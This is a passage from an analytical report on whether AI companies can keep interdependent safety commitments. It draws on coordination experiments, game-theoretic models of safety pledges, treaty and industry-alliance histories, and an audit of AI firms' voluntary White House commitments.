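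The sessions without a history show that doubts about newcomers, and newcomers' own doubts, can undo early success. In each of those sessions, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round, so a single cautious student didn't cause the collapse.

In a related experiment that Weber describes, four students acted as managers and decided when to add members to their groups. All four added people too quickly, and effort fell. Two started again, added members more slowly, and reached twelve members with minimum effort levels of 6 and 7. This suggests admitting the next member after a run of success instead of on a fixed date.

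Players may be able to form large, high-effort groups without a manager. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave and merge groups in a weakest-link game where larger groups earned more. Large groups with high effort eventually prevailed in most of the experimental communities. These groups grew from small ones whose members worked at full effort and did not panic when effort occasionally dipped.

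A shared safety test could grow this way, with two or three companies running it first, publishing what each of them delivered, and then admitting others who had read the record. A joint slowdown is harder to grow because two AI companies that slow down alone get little of the benefit and lose ground to the four that don't, whereas Weber's pairs earned the full reward for coordinating before their groups grew. Growth also doesn't help an agreement that everyone has already signed and nobody is keeping. Weber says the results offer no prescription for a large group already stuck at low effort.

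### Rewards for joint success

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) tested a remedy on groups that were already stuck at low effort. Four players acted as employees of a firm whose profit depended on the lowest effort among them, and each received a bonus tied to that profit. The bonus rate started low, and effort typically fell to the lowest possible level. The experimenters then raised the rate.

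Effort recovered when the bonus rate rose, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Once a group had reached a higher effort, lowering the rate had little effect. Increases helped less in groups with a longer history of failure, but they still helped. Restarting the game without changing the bonus did not work.

The theory correctly predicts that a higher reward raises effort. Because a higher reward lowers the cost ratio, the theory also predicts that a larger increase should help more and that removing it should hurt, but both predictions are wrong. Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked mainly as a signal for everyone to move at once. Almost every player raised effort when the reward rose, however large the increase, and when enough of them raised it a lot, the others usually followed. The learning models that Brandts and Cooper tried on the data could not reproduce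 this. The simulated players judged each round by itself, and those who didn't respond at first pulled the firm back to low effort.

The finding that gains outlast the reward conflicts with the Texas A&M experiment, where groups reached the highest effort while effort was free, but their effort collapsed as soon as they had to pay for it again. Those groups had 14 to 16 members instead of four, which may fully explain the difference. It may also matter that Brandts and Cooper's players paid for their effort throughout. A player who saw three colleagues choose high effort learned that they were willing to pay for it, which the player could not have learned if effort had been free.

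For AI companies, the equivalent might be a benefit, such as quicker approval as a supplier, that a government or a large customer gives to all signatories once their joint test is running. On this evidence, a modest benefit announced to everybody on the same day could work as well as a generous one. This doesn't apply to free-riding, where the reward has to exceed what a company gains by cheating.

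### Talk before play

The least expensive remedy is to let the parties say what they intend to do. Economists call this cheap talk when the messages are free and non-binding.

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, ran 28 sessions with nine players each. Twelve used the weakest-link game with the Texas A&M payoffs, and sixteen used the version in which earnings depend on the group's median effort. In the sessions with messages, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 before each of the eight rounds, and everyone then saw how many players had sent each number. The messages helped groups reach the best outcome. Players frequently did what they had announced, even though the groups' messages were not unanimous.

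Theory allows this result but doesn't require it, because players can always ignore what others say. The argument for talk is that a player who announces 7 and expects the others to believe it does best by choosing 7. The economist Robert Aumann objected that a player might announce 7 whatever they meant to do, because nobody in the weakest-link game is worse off if the others try harder. The announcement may therefore reveal nothing. The players' frequent honesty fits the first argument better, although Blume and Ortmann call the evidence on these mechanisms mixed.

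Aumann's objection is much stronger in a joint slowdown. A company that plans to race ahead has a reason to promise restraint, because it gains if its rivals believe the promise. The promise doesn't commit the company either, because it still gains by breaking its word.

Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* finds a similar division in a model of inexperienced players who reason only a few steps about what the others will do. Talk helps when the players have a common interest, each player's effort benefits the others, and one player's effort makes another's more worthwhile. In some other games, letting both sides talk lowers their payoffs.

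Even in weakest-link games, the evidence on communication is mixed. Weber cites two experiments in which large groups struggled to coordinate although they could communicate. The format of the communication may matter. Blume and Ortmann let every player send a message in every round and showed everyone the full count of messages, which is more than most diplomatic statements or joint press releases provide.

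Messages that cost money to send are harder to dismiss. Blume and Ortmann describe two earlier experiments with the median game in which players had to buy the right to take part, at auction in one and at a fixed price in the other. Both led groups to the best outcome. With the payoffs in Blume and Ortmann's median game, someone who pays $1.05 to play loses money unless the group settles at 5 or above, so paying is evidence that the person expects it to. A substantial joining fee could provide similar evidence about signatories to a voluntary commitment, provided that they value the joint result. If they value the publicity of joining instead, they may pay the fee and deliver nothing.

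### Smaller steps, common minimums and review

Finer steps can also help groups raise their effort. In another median-game experiment that Blume and Ortmann cite, groups of seven chose from a much finer scale of effort levels, and some gradually moved up it. In a weakest-link experiment, the number of rounds mattered a great deal. With finer steps or more rounds, a player risks less by trying a higher effort once to see whether anyone follows.

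Duffy and colleagues tested staged giving where players can free-ride. People contributed more to a joint project when they could give over several rounds instead of one. Contrary to Marx and Matthews's theory, the improvement did not depend on a jump in benefits at completion. More surprisingly, it did not depend on whether players could respond to what others had given, so the experiment supports staged giving more than it supports this usual explanation of why it works.

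Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment gave the theory more support. Groups that negotiated one common minimum cooperated more than groups whose members made separate pledges, and more than groups that tried to agree on a tailored contribution for each member. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested "pledge and review", the approach of the Paris Agreement, in which each party announces its contribution and the others then assess it. Review affected pledges more than actual contributions.

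These experiments measure success differently, so their results can't be used to rank the remedies. They suggest that small measures work better against doubt that others will deliver than against free-riding. A small bonus or a round of messages changed the behavior of whole groups in games where everyone wanted the same outcome. In the review experiment, where each player could gain by giving less, promises were easier to change than payments.

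### Codes of conduct and the size of the group

Evolutionary simulations offer another way to study broken pledges and unequal costs. As in Li, Cong and Wang's population model, players tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally switch strategies at random. The main result is how much of the time each strategy prevails. There are only a few real frontier developers, and they don't copy one another across hundreds of separate races, so the simulations are most useful for showing which assumptions make a rule succeed.

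LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, simulate the spread of ethical codes for AI research. A population of 100 divides into groups of up to 20. Each member that follows the code gives up a fraction of its resources. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in that group risks a loss. Compliance spreads more easily when followers give up little, when the expected loss is large, when fewer followers are needed to avoid that risk, and when groups are small.

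Group size, like a quorum, changes how often one member's choice decides the outcome. Suppose half of a population follows a code, and the code succeeds in a group if at least half of the members follow it. One member's choice then decides the outcome 50% of the time in a group of two, 25% in a group of ten, and 18% in a group of twenty. A member gains by following the code only if the cost of doing so is less than that percentage of the expected loss.

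LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend small, decentralised, voluntary agreements that each cover a few policies. UNESCO was drafting a recommendation on AI ethics for its 193 member states at the time, and they applied the same argument to it. They saw little reason to expect it to achieve more than the 84 sets of principles an earlier survey had counted.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to frontier developers. First, it assumes that each group suffers only for its own failures. That may be true of a laboratory's research practices, but a dangerous AI model built by one company threatens the others too, so splitting six companies into three pairs would still leave each pair exposed to the others' failures. Second, it assumes that anyone who agrees to follow the code does follow it, so it can explain why parties sign but can't be used to predict whether they will deliver.

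### Who pays for arranging the agreement

*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that can each adopt a more profitable or a less profitable technology. If both adopt the same one, they compete away part of the benefit, so they do best by adopting different ones. AI companies have a similar problem when they agree to build different parts of a shared test suite instead of six copies of the easiest part.

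One firm can pay to propose an agreement, and a firm that accepts and then breaks it owes compensation. In one example, the better technology is worth 5 to a firm that has it alone, and the other technology is worth 1. If the agreement costs 1 to arrange, the proposer takes the better technology and pays its partner 1.5, so each ends up with 2.5. Such proposals spread when they cost less to arrange than the pair gains by coordinating and the compensation for breach is large enough.

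With more firms, the cost of arranging the agreement becomes a serious obstacle. In an example with five firms, coordination raises the average payoff from 0.2 to 2.6, a total gain of 12. Yet firms that propose agreements can compete successfully only if arranging one costs less than about 1.05, under 9% of that gain. Otherwise they lose to firms that accept and keep any fair agreement but never propose one, and so get the same result without paying to arrange it. By the same formula, if each firm's gain stays the same, the limit with sixteen firms is below 2% of the total gain. Ogbo and colleagues mention having an outside party arrange commitments, as a publicly funded secretariat might do for AI companies.

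Broken promises hardly matter in this model, because a firm that breaks its promise mostly ends up competing with its partner. In the two-firm example, where technologies lose half their benefit if both firms adopt them, the agreement needs no compensation for breach if arranging it costs less than about 0.67. At a cost of 1, compensation of just over 0.25 is enough. Ogbo and colleagues therefore leave dishonest signatories out of the version with many firms. Their results apply to agreements on who does what, and would be a poor guide to agreements that a signatory can profit from breaking.

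### Sanctions for breaking a pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) simulates a race in which a company can gain by breaking a pledge. Two companies compete for a large prize, which they share if they finish together. A company that skips safety work develops faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example), but if it wins, it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

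The table gives each company's approximate payoff when that probability is 60%. The prize is worth 100 for each round of development at the safe speed, and the figures leave out the small income that companies earn along the way.

| Company A | B develops safely | B skips safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Develops safely | 50 | 0 |
| Skips safety work | 60 | 30 |

This is the free-riding problem again. It exists when the probability of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is how many times as fast a company is without safety work. Here, that range is 33% to 78%. Below it, the two companies together earn more by taking the risk. Above it, companies choose safety without any rule. From about 67% to 78%, the companies face a coordination problem, but the simulated population still drifts towards unsafe development because being the only safe company is so costly.

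Han and colleagues compare two policies. The first punishes any company that skips safety work by slowing its development. The second lets two companies choose whether to sign a safety pledge, which binds only if both sign. Signatories that break a binding pledge are punished, while a company that doesn't sign can skip safety work without punishment. In the main version, signatories also skip safety work when the other company hasn't signed, so a company can't free-ride by refusing to sign. Safety outcomes were similar in another version, where signatories did the safety work whether or not the other company signed.

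The pledge did better than punishing everyone in two situations. When punishment was cheap and effective, punishing everyone made companies develop safely even when risk was low and both would have earned more by developing unsafely. The pledge avoided this because companies didn't sign it. When punishment was expensive for the company imposing it, punishing everyone left unsafe development common across much of the intermediate range of risk, and the pledge reduced it. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

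The first advantage exists only because the regulator can't tell how risky a given race is. If it could, it would punish unsafe development in the middle range and leave low-risk races alone. Han and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely early in a technology's life. But they judge over-regulation only by what the two companies earn. If a disaster also cost the public as much as the prize is worth, the highest risk at which skipping safety work is best overall would fall from 33% to 17%, and much of what counts as over-regulation in the model would be sensible caution.

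The outcome also depends on the sanction, which Han and colleagues call essential, and on how much imposing it slows the punisher. When the punisher slows only a little, an honest company that punishes a cheat goes from a speed of 1 to 0.7 while the cheat drops from 1.5 to 0.5, so the honest company wins the race. In the most harmful case, the honest company stops altogether. Companies that sign in bad faith can then survive in the population because punishing them hurts the punisher so much.

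The table gives a rough idea of how strong a sanction has to be. At a 60% risk, a company whose partner keeps the pledge gets 60 by cheating and 50 by complying. Reducing the cheating company's speed by 0.25, or one sixth, removes the gain. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to be twice as large. The model assumes that a signatory's unsafe development is always discovered, which can't be taken for granted when the work happens inside a company's own laboratory.

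The model also has only two companies. In an earlier version of the race with more companies, the range of conditions in which they choose safety without any rule disappeared as their number grew, so larger groups would presumably need sanctions more. Han and colleagues leave pledges among several companies to future work. If there were six companies, they would have to decide whether a pledge still binds five of them when the sixth refuses to sign, and whether the five could punish one of their own without falling too far behind the sixth.

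## The record of treaties and industry alliances outside AI

States and banks have made interdependent promises with far more at stake than students have in laboratory games. Some of these agreements are decades old, so they also show what happens when a few parties delay the others for years.

### A test ban that needs all 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 but is still not in force, because it takes effect only 180 days after all 44 states named in it have ratified it. Ratification formally turns a signature into a legal obligation. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing to verify the ban, the 44 states took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had a nuclear power or research reactor at the time.

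The nuclear test ban treaty can't take effect until all 44 states on a specified list have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists five states that have signed but not ratified (the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel) and three that have done neither (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The ninth, Russia, ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026. However, 144 of those 179 states are not on the list, so their ratifications bring the treaty no closer to taking effect.

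The ratification dates suggest that the holdouts are refusing to ratify rather than running late. Thirty of the 44 required states had ratified by the end of 2000. If the rest had kept ratifying at the same proportional rate, only about one would have been missing by early 2012. Eight were still missing after Indonesia ratified that February. No other required state has ratified since, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More time helps when parties are delayed for separate reasons, but after this treaty's first few years, most of the remaining states didn't want to ratify.

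Each state holding out on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can cite the others' failure to ratify. The US Senate voted against ratification by 51 to 48 in 1999, and Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When Tonga ratified, the Russian foreign ministry welcomed the decision and accused Washington of having obstructed the treaty for years, as Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports. The complaint about the United States is fair as far as it goes, but Russia was by then a holdout itself, and US ratification would still have left eight states missing.

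This blame-shifting happens in public, since anyone can look up who has ratified. Each state that hasn't can still argue that its own ratification would change nothing. Joint statements don't always name individual states in their main text. One on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expresses regret at the withdrawal of ratification "by one Annex 2 State" and names Russia only in an appendix listing all nine states that haven't ratified.

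Much of the verification system works anyway. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories to detect the shock waves and radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, or 91% of the total. Some of the holdouts have helped to build the system. China had a station certified in 2025. Russia hosts 32 facilities, the last of which was certified in December 2023, shortly after Moscow revoked its ratification. In an interview with Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, CTBTO head Robert Floyd confirms that Russia still sends its data to Vienna.

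The monitoring network can work without every country's participation. Each station improves the coverage a little, so 293 stations work nearly as well as 321, unless the gaps fall where somebody wants to test. But the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries have rehearsed one in Namibia, with one team playing the inspectors and another the inspected state.

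Provisional arrangements also need money every year. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, down from about 94% a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 signatories had paid in full. It has also extended the life of major equipment to delay replacing it, and warns that it can't keep doing so.

States have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty explains at most part of this decline. The United States last tested in 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature, and the largest nuclear powers have kept voluntary moratoria since the 1990s. The treaty and its monitors may have helped to sustain those moratoria, but we can't know what would have happened without them. The moratoria are also easier to abandon than a treaty in force would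 be, and late in 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because all 44 listed states must ratify it. If any 35 had been enough, it would have taken effect before the end of the 2000s. But it would have bound almost none of the states most likely to test, because Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed countries that have ratified. Members would have gained the right to inspect each other, which is of limited use when those states are not members.

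The strict rule would not have kept the 44 together afterwards either, because any party may leave with six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026).

### How Russia became pivotal to the Kyoto Protocol

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The protocol could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

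The Kyoto Protocol met its requirement for the number of parties on 23 May 2002, when Iceland became the 55th, according to the United Nations treaty record. Meeting the emissions requirement took another two and a half years because President George W. Bush had withdrawn American support in 2001. Without the United States, Russia's ratification became vital, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* explains.

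Russia had 17% of the emissions listed for the Kyoto Protocol. While the United States was still expected to join, the other countries could have reached 83% without Russia, so they didn't need it to ratify. Without both Russia and the United States, they couldn't reach the 55% required for the protocol to take effect, which implies an American share of more than 28%. The American withdrawal therefore gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the protocol came into force ninety days later. The United States signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

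The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, started much more smoothly. For the treaty to take effect, UNEP's *Article 16* required eleven ratifications from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals in 1986. The parties met both conditions in time for the planned start on 1 January 1989, according to a footnote to the treaty text in the Omani legal database Qanoon.

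| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | About 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including listed countries with 55% of the group's 1990 emissions | Just over 7 years |
| Test-ban treaty | All 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

A low threshold doesn't explain how quickly the Montreal Protocol took effect, since it required a two-thirds share and Kyoto required only 55%. Both protocols required ratification by parties that made up a set share, while the test ban required it from every country on a list, so neither protocol gave a named party a veto. A party can still gain a veto when a large participant drops out, as happened with Kyoto. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, an agreement that required, say, two-thirds of the industry's computing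 power could easily give the second-largest company a veto.

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that did not join. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them. Kyoto had no such measure. If Barrett's argument about trade sanctions, described with the theory of fallback rules, is right, this difference should have mattered. Montreal also allowed for something like a substitute provider, since one party could take over part of another's production, for example when plant closures threatened supply (treaty text in the British foreign ministry's series, FCDO 1990).

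Comparing the Montreal and Kyoto protocols can't establish how much Montreal's trade measures achieved, because Montreal covered a small group of chemicals that manufacturers could replace, while Kyoto covered fuels used throughout the economy. Montreal was the cheaper treaty and might well have started sooner even under Kyoto's rules. The comparison better supports a more modest point, that you learn little from counting signatories when a few of them account for most of the problem.

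### A hundred billion dollars with no agreed shares

In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. They later extended the goal to 2025, but never agreed how much each of them would pay.

Developed countries reached their USD 100 billion climate finance goal two years late. OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024) gives the total for 2022 and the increase on the year before, and the 2021 figure below is the difference between the two. The later totals come from OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

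| Year | Total, billions of dollars | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 89.6 | −10.4 |
| 2022 | 115.9 | +15.9 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | +32.8 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | +36.7 |

Who was responsible for the missing $10.4 billion in 2021 depends on how much each country owed. Suppose there are only two donors, A and B, with equal national incomes, but A produces two-thirds of their combined emissions. Each pays $45 billion toward the $100 billion. If they should split it by income, each owes $50 billion and is $5 billion short. If they should split it by emissions, A owes $67 billion and is $22 billion short, while B has paid $12 billion more than its share. B can then argue in good faith that A caused the whole shortfall, while A can argue in good faith that both did.

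The theory of hidden effort treats blame as a problem of monitoring, but in this example everyone knows exactly what A and B paid. Even a full audit couldn't establish who had failed, because the negotiators didn't specify which measure to judge the payments by. A donor can therefore shift the blame without lying, by choosing the measure that favors it.

Slow reporting makes this easier. The OECD confirmed in May 2024 that donors had met the goal in 2022, and it published the 2023 and 2024 totals in May 2026. Data for 2025, the last year of the goal, won't be available before 2027, according to the OECD. By the time anyone can tell whether donors met the goal in a given year, their governments may have changed and a new goal may be in place.

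The goal did better than an all-or-nothing agreement would have with the same donors. Because contributions add up, recipients got nearly $90 billion in 2021 instead of nothing, and generous donors could later make up for reluctant ones. The total rose 30% in 2022, the largest increase the OECD had recorded, and reached a level the organisation had not expected before 2025. Embarrassment over the missed date may have contributed to that increase, but the totals don't show why donors spent more.

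The totals also don't measure how much the money was worth to recipients. Loans made up 73% of public climate finance in 2023 and 67% in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). A loan counts towards the goal even though the recipient has to repay it. A donor can therefore raise its contribution cheaply by lending, and every donor that shares the target has the same incentive to do so.

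In November 2024 governments adopted a successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Like the earlier goal, it sets no national shares. The old and new totals may not be quite comparable, but if they are, reaching $300 billion from the 2024 level would take growth of about 7% a year. The total grew by 3% from 2023 to 2024.

### Climate pledges that wait for finance

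Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate pledge. Most developing countries have made at least part of theirs conditional on help from abroad, usually money, technology or training. Typically, a country names one level of emissions it will reach on its own and a lower one it will reach with support.

The donors' promise is also conditional. According to the OECD, developed countries set the $100 billion goal "in the context of meaningful mitigation action and transparency on implementation" by the recipients. Because the recipients' promise to act depends in turn on receiving the money, both sides can do nothing without clearly breaking their word.

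An agreed test of whether the condition has been met might prevent this, but the Paris pledges mostly lack one. Countries often don't say how much support would be enough. Donors spent $136.7 billion worldwide, but that total doesn't show whether a particular country got the finance for power stations that its pledge depends on. Donors and recipients may also disagree about whether a loan counts as support. Official reports on the new finance goal aren't due to start until 2028, which leaves a country with a 2030 target little time to act on them.

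This makes delivery hard to judge. If a country misses its conditional target, it can blame the donors, perhaps rightly. If it reaches the target, the cause may have been the finance or cheaper solar panels, so counting successes and failures would not show whether the conditions worked. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, review changed pledges more than contributions, which is another reason not to treat an ambitious conditional target as a forecast.

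A better-written condition would specify an amount, whether loans count, a date and who certifies the result. Most AI companies that might promise to slow down if others do would find naming the certifier hardest, because each would want a say in the choice.

### The bank alliance that shrank until it closed

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative, asked banks to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, but banks began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law (Reuters, *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025).

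In April 2025 the remaining members tried to make it easier to stay by voting to relax the requirement to align their business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, but members kept leaving. UBS (2025), a founding member, left in August after what it called an annual assessment of its memberships, and said that its ambition to lead on sustainability was unchanged. At the end of that month, after several other prominent members had left, the alliance suspended its work and put its future to a vote, according to *Zeroing Out* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025). On 3 October it announced that it had ceased operations.

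Each bank had promised to meet targets for its own lending, but the banks still depended on one another in at least two ways. One bank's refusal to finance an oil field matters less if another bank will lend the money. A bank that draws political attacks for its membership is also safer when many other banks belong than when only a few remain.

One departure can unravel an alliance. Suppose six banks belong to one, each gains 1 for every other member, and membership costs them 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 4.9. Each gains 5 and wants to stay. Political pressure then raises the highest cost from 4.9 to 5.1, and that bank leaves. The other five now gain only 4 each, so the bank with a cost of 4.5 leaves too. That reduces the gain to 3 and drives out the next bank, and so on until none are left. If each bank had instead gained 5 regardless of who else belonged, the 0.2 increase would have driven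 out only the first bank.

The dates fit this account but don't prove it. American politics may have made membership less attractive to every bank with business in the United States, in which case the members would have left one after another without reacting to each other. UBS is Swiss but has a large American business, and it attributed its decision to its own review. I think a mixture of the two explanations is most plausible, though the departure dates aren't enough to show how much each contributed.

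Loosening the terms was a reasonable attempt to keep the most reluctant members, but it addressed the cost of meeting the targets when much of the pressure was about belonging to the alliance. A weaker standard can save an agreement from free-riders only if they objected to the standard. Loosening the terms also made membership less valuable to any bank that had joined to show it was serious.

Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reports that the members' last decision ended the alliance as a membership body but kept its guidance on setting targets publicly available. A bank can use the guidance alone without being accused of joining a cartel. As with the test-ban monitors, the part that survived does not require everyone to participate.

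Three weeks after the closure, researchers at the London School of Economics published TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), which assessed banks' climate policies on 77 indicators. No bank in the assessment had committed to end all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and 61% had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. With delivery this limited, the alliance may have lost fewer real commitments than the number of exits suggests. A fair test of how much the closure changed banks' lending would have to compare members with similar banks that never joined.

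### How far these cases carry over to AI companies

These agreements are a poor sample for estimating how often an agreement among AI companies would fail. All are well known, some because they went wrong, which biases the sample toward failure. Agreements that negotiators abandoned before they had a text are missing, which biases it the other way. Negotiators also choose their rules to suit the problem. They may demand full participation precisely when a single absence would be dangerous and the parties distrust each other, so strict rules will often accompany failure without causing it.

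Treaties and industry alliances outside AI are most useful as evidence of what can happen, because one clear example is enough to show that something is possible. For instance, a named holdout can block a treaty for thirty years, and a threshold can make an uninvolved party pivotal.

AI companies differ from states in ways that make collective commitments easier in some respects and harder in others. No authority can compel the United States or China to ratify a treaty, but a government can pass a law that binds every company on its territory. A company can also commit itself without a senate's approval, though it can leave just as fast, as UBS did with a press release. There are fewer frontier developers than parties to any of these agreements, which makes unanimity easier to reach and each refusal more damaging.

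Compliance with an AI agreement would also be harder to check. Seismic stations in other countries can record a nuclear explosion without the tester's permission. Outsiders have no comparable way to see what a company is doing inside its data centres, so an AI agreement would depend much more on access that the companies grant.

Of these cases, the banks' climate alliance comes closest to AI in its members' motives. A bank that drops its climate target can lend to borrowers its rivals turn away, much as a developer that keeps training can win customers from those that stop. But a 2050 target costs a bank fairly little in its first few years, while a developer that pauses could start losing business within months. If banks left when the cost of staying was still modest, a joint slowdown in AI would probably come under strain sooner than the alliance did.

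## Audits of AI companies' safety pledges

Auditors of AI companies' safety pledges must rely mostly on what the companies publish. They have examined the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Most of these promises concern a company's own conduct, so they are largely parallel. The audits still matter for interdependent commitments because they show how often a group of AI companies all do the same thing.

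### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run a model, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, and study risks to society. They would support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand AI.

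The White House set out the commitments in three pages and created no procedure for checking them. It also changed their scope between the first two rounds. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then released, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, the commitments might never have applied to any model from a company that stayed behind the frontier.

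### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

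OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score is 54% in the published version's summary, 53.3% in its results section and 52% in the summary of a preprint.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The results section gives the average as 22.9%, and the difference comes from Palantir. It gets full marks by default in the detailed scores because, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't build frontier models, but it counts as a zero in the 17% average. No company earned full marks with evidence of its own, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

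Wang and colleagues scored silence as failure, though they acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof. How much this matters depends on how likely companies are to publicise keeping that promise. If half of all companies have an insider-threat programme but only one in five of those would say so in public, a silent company still has a 44% chance of having one, so its silence is almost uninformative. Companies that offer rewards for reporting flaws want people to know. If half of all companies have such a scheme and 95% of those publicise it, a silent company has only a 5% chance of having one. The average of 34% for outside reporting is therefore better evidence of broken promises than the lower figure for weights.

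Even for model weights, the need for secrecy only partly justifies companies' limited disclosure. At least one company disclosed something on each of the three indicators, which suggests to Wang and colleagues that others could disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights.

The audit can also be too generous, because it relies on companies' own accounts. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers did reject some claims of success. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a reward scheme for reporting security flaws but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

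An earlier check relied even more on the companies' own accounts. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and outside reporting, which broadly matches their own findings.

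The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. These companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Membership earned a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, the gap narrows from 34 percentage points to just over 30, so most of it has some other cause.

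Early signatories also scored higher. The July 2023 group averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. But the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 37%. The data therefore can't separate the effects of signing early, belonging to the Forum, and being a large company that builds frontier models. They also can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed.

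### The same scores if everyone had to deliver

An average is a sensible measure of independent promises, but the right measure is the lowest score when success depends on every company delivering. The averages and lowest scores in this table come from the company-by-company results that Wang and colleagues published, with Palantir counted as a zero on model weights.

| Commitment | Average | Lowest score | Companies at zero |
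|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 0% | 6 |
| Sharing information | 52% | 25% | 0 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 0% | 11 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | 0% | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 0% | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 14% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 25% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 5 |

Five of the eight commitments, including one with an average score of 92%, would score zero if every company had to deliver. Only two of the 30 indicators were met by all sixteen companies. Each company had joined a body for sharing information and had described what its models can do, which also helps to market them.

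A quorum would have helped at first, then much less.

| Companies that must meet an indicator | Indicators that pass, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 2 |
| 15 | 6 |
| 14 | 7 |
| 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 |

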